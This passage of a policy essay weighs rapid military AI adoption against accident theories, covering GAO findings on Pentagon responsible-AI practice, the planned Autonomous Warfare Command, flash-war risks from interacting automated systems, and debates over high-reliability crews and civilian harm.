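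GAO looked more closely at AI in October 2026, surveying officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach people about the guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorized posts.

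Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, if the officials building a system do not know whether anyone will monitor it in use, the department falls far short of the preoccupation with failure that Weick and his colleagues described. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by late October. An earlier GAO review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, also called for collecting lessons more systematically.

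The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could improve matters or make them worse. Hegseth announced it on September 30 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters with some of the powers of a service. A November 30 memo sets a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating and calls for new career fields in robotics (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

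These careers could give drone operators the long experience that chief petty officers bring to a flight deck. One headquarters could also control design, training and operation together, as Naval Reactors does. But Rickover's engineers were able to refuse to rush, and nothing in the new command's announced mission gives a technical office the power to say that a system is not ready. The mission is to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly and to win "the cost exchange" by destroying things worth more than the drones it loses.

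### The case for moving fast

Supporters of rapid adoption think delay kills people too. If an enemy has better drones or plans attacks faster, troops will die while their own side is still testing. The June memorandum argues that AI can protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. It also accuses America's competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight, in which case holding back would not keep it off the battlefield.

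Ground-collision avoidance is good evidence for part of this argument. An experimental F-16 flew with a version of the system in the late 1990s, in a program with Sweden, but the Air Force did not put the system into service until 2014. Pilots flew into the ground in the years between, and fielding an earlier version might have saved some of them. But the later version was less likely to interfere with a pilot, so some of the delay led to a better system.

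The January strategy also calls for small teams to give operators AI and collect their comments within days instead of years. Ding's lifecycle theory supports this, since the Navy might have fixed the Aegis display if more sailors had tried it early. The Pentagon now applies a similar approach to ordinary programming. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance took effect on September 8.

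These are strong reasons to adopt some systems quickly, but they do not apply equally to all four uses. Speed matters most in air defense and drone warfare, where an enemy can exploit every week of delay. These are also the tightly coupled uses, where errors are hardest to correct. A bad office assistant is easy to replace, so a force can safely learn to use one by trial and error. Spending an hour checking a list of buildings to bomb usually gives up little military advantage. It would make more sense to set a different pace for each use than to require that every new model be installed within 30 days.

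Battlefield testing is an extreme version of the same policy. Brave1, a Ukrainian government program, invites foreign companies to try weapons in the war, and its head has advertised that they need not wait months for permits. Sullivan objects that the companies get the data while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk of failure. He is right, but Ukrainians also bear the risk of not having the weapons, so their government can reasonably accept a less proven drone while it fights an invasion. A country at peace has time to test and cannot justify the same choice on those grounds.

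### When rival systems meet

Even a well-tested system can behave unexpectedly when it interacts with an opponent's system. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two online booksellers offering an out-of-print book about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, probably to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because the second seller planned to buy the first's copy if it got an order. Each round multiplied the prices by about 1.268, a rate that takes a $50 book to the peak price of $23.7 million in about 55 rounds. Neither program had malfunctioned, and either seller could have tested its own rule without finding a problem.

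Scharre fears that armed forces could produce a "flash war" in the same way. One side's drones might move closer to get a better view, the other side's might treat this as an attack, and both might fire before their commanders understood what had started the exchange. A similar event has already happened in financial markets. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes. A five-second pause in a major futures market helped stop the fall.

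The exchange could order that pause because all the traders used its market. Rival armies share no institution that could do the same, and they hide how their systems work. If each side updated its software once a month on different days, the combination of versions in use would change 24 times a year, and neither side could test most of the combinations. The Pentagon's January strategy funds more simulations of AI-enabled opponents, which may reveal some bad interactions, but the designers of those simulations have to guess how software they have never seen behaves.

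Evidence about military escalation is still limited. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report, describes a wargame set in Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game cannot show how often this would happen in a real crisis.

An accident in March 2022 shows the value of slower decisions. India mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometers into Pakistan and killed nobody. Pakistan tracked it and did not retaliate, and India later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Pakistani commanders had a chance to notice that a single missile made little sense as an attack. An automated system that relied only on the missile's track might have missed this.

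In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover drones or conventional missiles, which are more likely to encounter each other first. States could also agree on minimum distances between unmanned ships or on signals that tell the other side a system has malfunctioned. Such rules would do for rival forces what separation rules do for aircraft. Compliance would be hard to verify, but both sides would have a reason to comply because neither wants its software to start a war.

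### What the theories get right

Scharre and Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, make the best-known case that military AI will have normal accidents. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre emphasized that a person who misjudges a target makes one mistake, while a flaw in an autonomous weapon may affect every copy before anyone can intervene. Maas argued in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018) that AI's opacity, its speed and the competition to deploy it fit Perrow's theory well. In a 2019 article comparing AI with nuclear weapons, he added that such accidents could defeat human control as a safeguard.

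Their argument is most convincing for swarms, groups of agents and encounters between rival systems. These produce interactions that designers cannot list in advance, and people may have no time to stop them. Better training will help a little, but the most useful measures are the ones Perrow recommended: use fewer of these systems, limit what they can do, or redesign them to leave more time. The argument is much weaker for office assistants and most target lists. These can produce terrible mistakes, but a force that chooses to check them has time.

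According to Dietterich, Scharre reported in *Army of None* (2018) that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes disaster, and suggested that only high-reliability organizations could use autonomous weapons safely. The Gettysburg, which hit a friendly plane, was also an Aegis cruiser. Other Aegis ships fought the Houthis for months without hitting one, so the practices may well have helped. But the Gettysburg's crew had missed most of its planned training with the strike group, which suggests that a ship can lose its reliability much faster than the Navy changes its equipment.

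Dietterich's rule allows only organizations that maintain high reliability to use dangerous AI, so a navy following it should approve particular crews for a limited time. When a crew loses its training days or half its experienced operators, its commander should switch the system to a more restricted mode until the crew qualifies again. In wartime, following the rule would sometimes mean limiting a weapon just when the commander most wanted it.

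Sullivan explains why many forces will be unwilling. He is responding to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, as electricity did, although they treat the military as an exception. (Their phrase is unrelated to normal accidents.) Hospitals and companies hesitate because a bad system can cost them money or lead to lawsuits. Armed forces compete with enemies and keep their failures secret, and other people often suffer for their mistakes. Sullivan cites Israel, where AI tools helped raise the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. The law judges civilian harm strike by strike, so the total can grow enormously even if every strike is lawful.

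Sullivan's argument extends Sagan's point about politics to AI, and it identifies a weakness in high-reliability theory. The organizations the Berkeley group studied suffered when they failed, and outsiders noticed quickly. A carrier that loses a jet loses a pilot and an expensive plane, so its crew and admirals want to know why. An army that bombs the wrong house may never find out, and some of its leaders may prefer not to. Sullivan's argument is strongest for mistakes that harm people on the other side. He probably goes too far if he means that the military suffers little from AI's failures in general, since weapons that fail in combat get soldiers killed and can lose wars.

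Forces could test whether AI's opacity explains slow error correction by recording how long they take to fix errors that endanger their own troops and errors that endanger civilians. If they fix the first kind in days and the second in years, opacity alone would not explain the delay.
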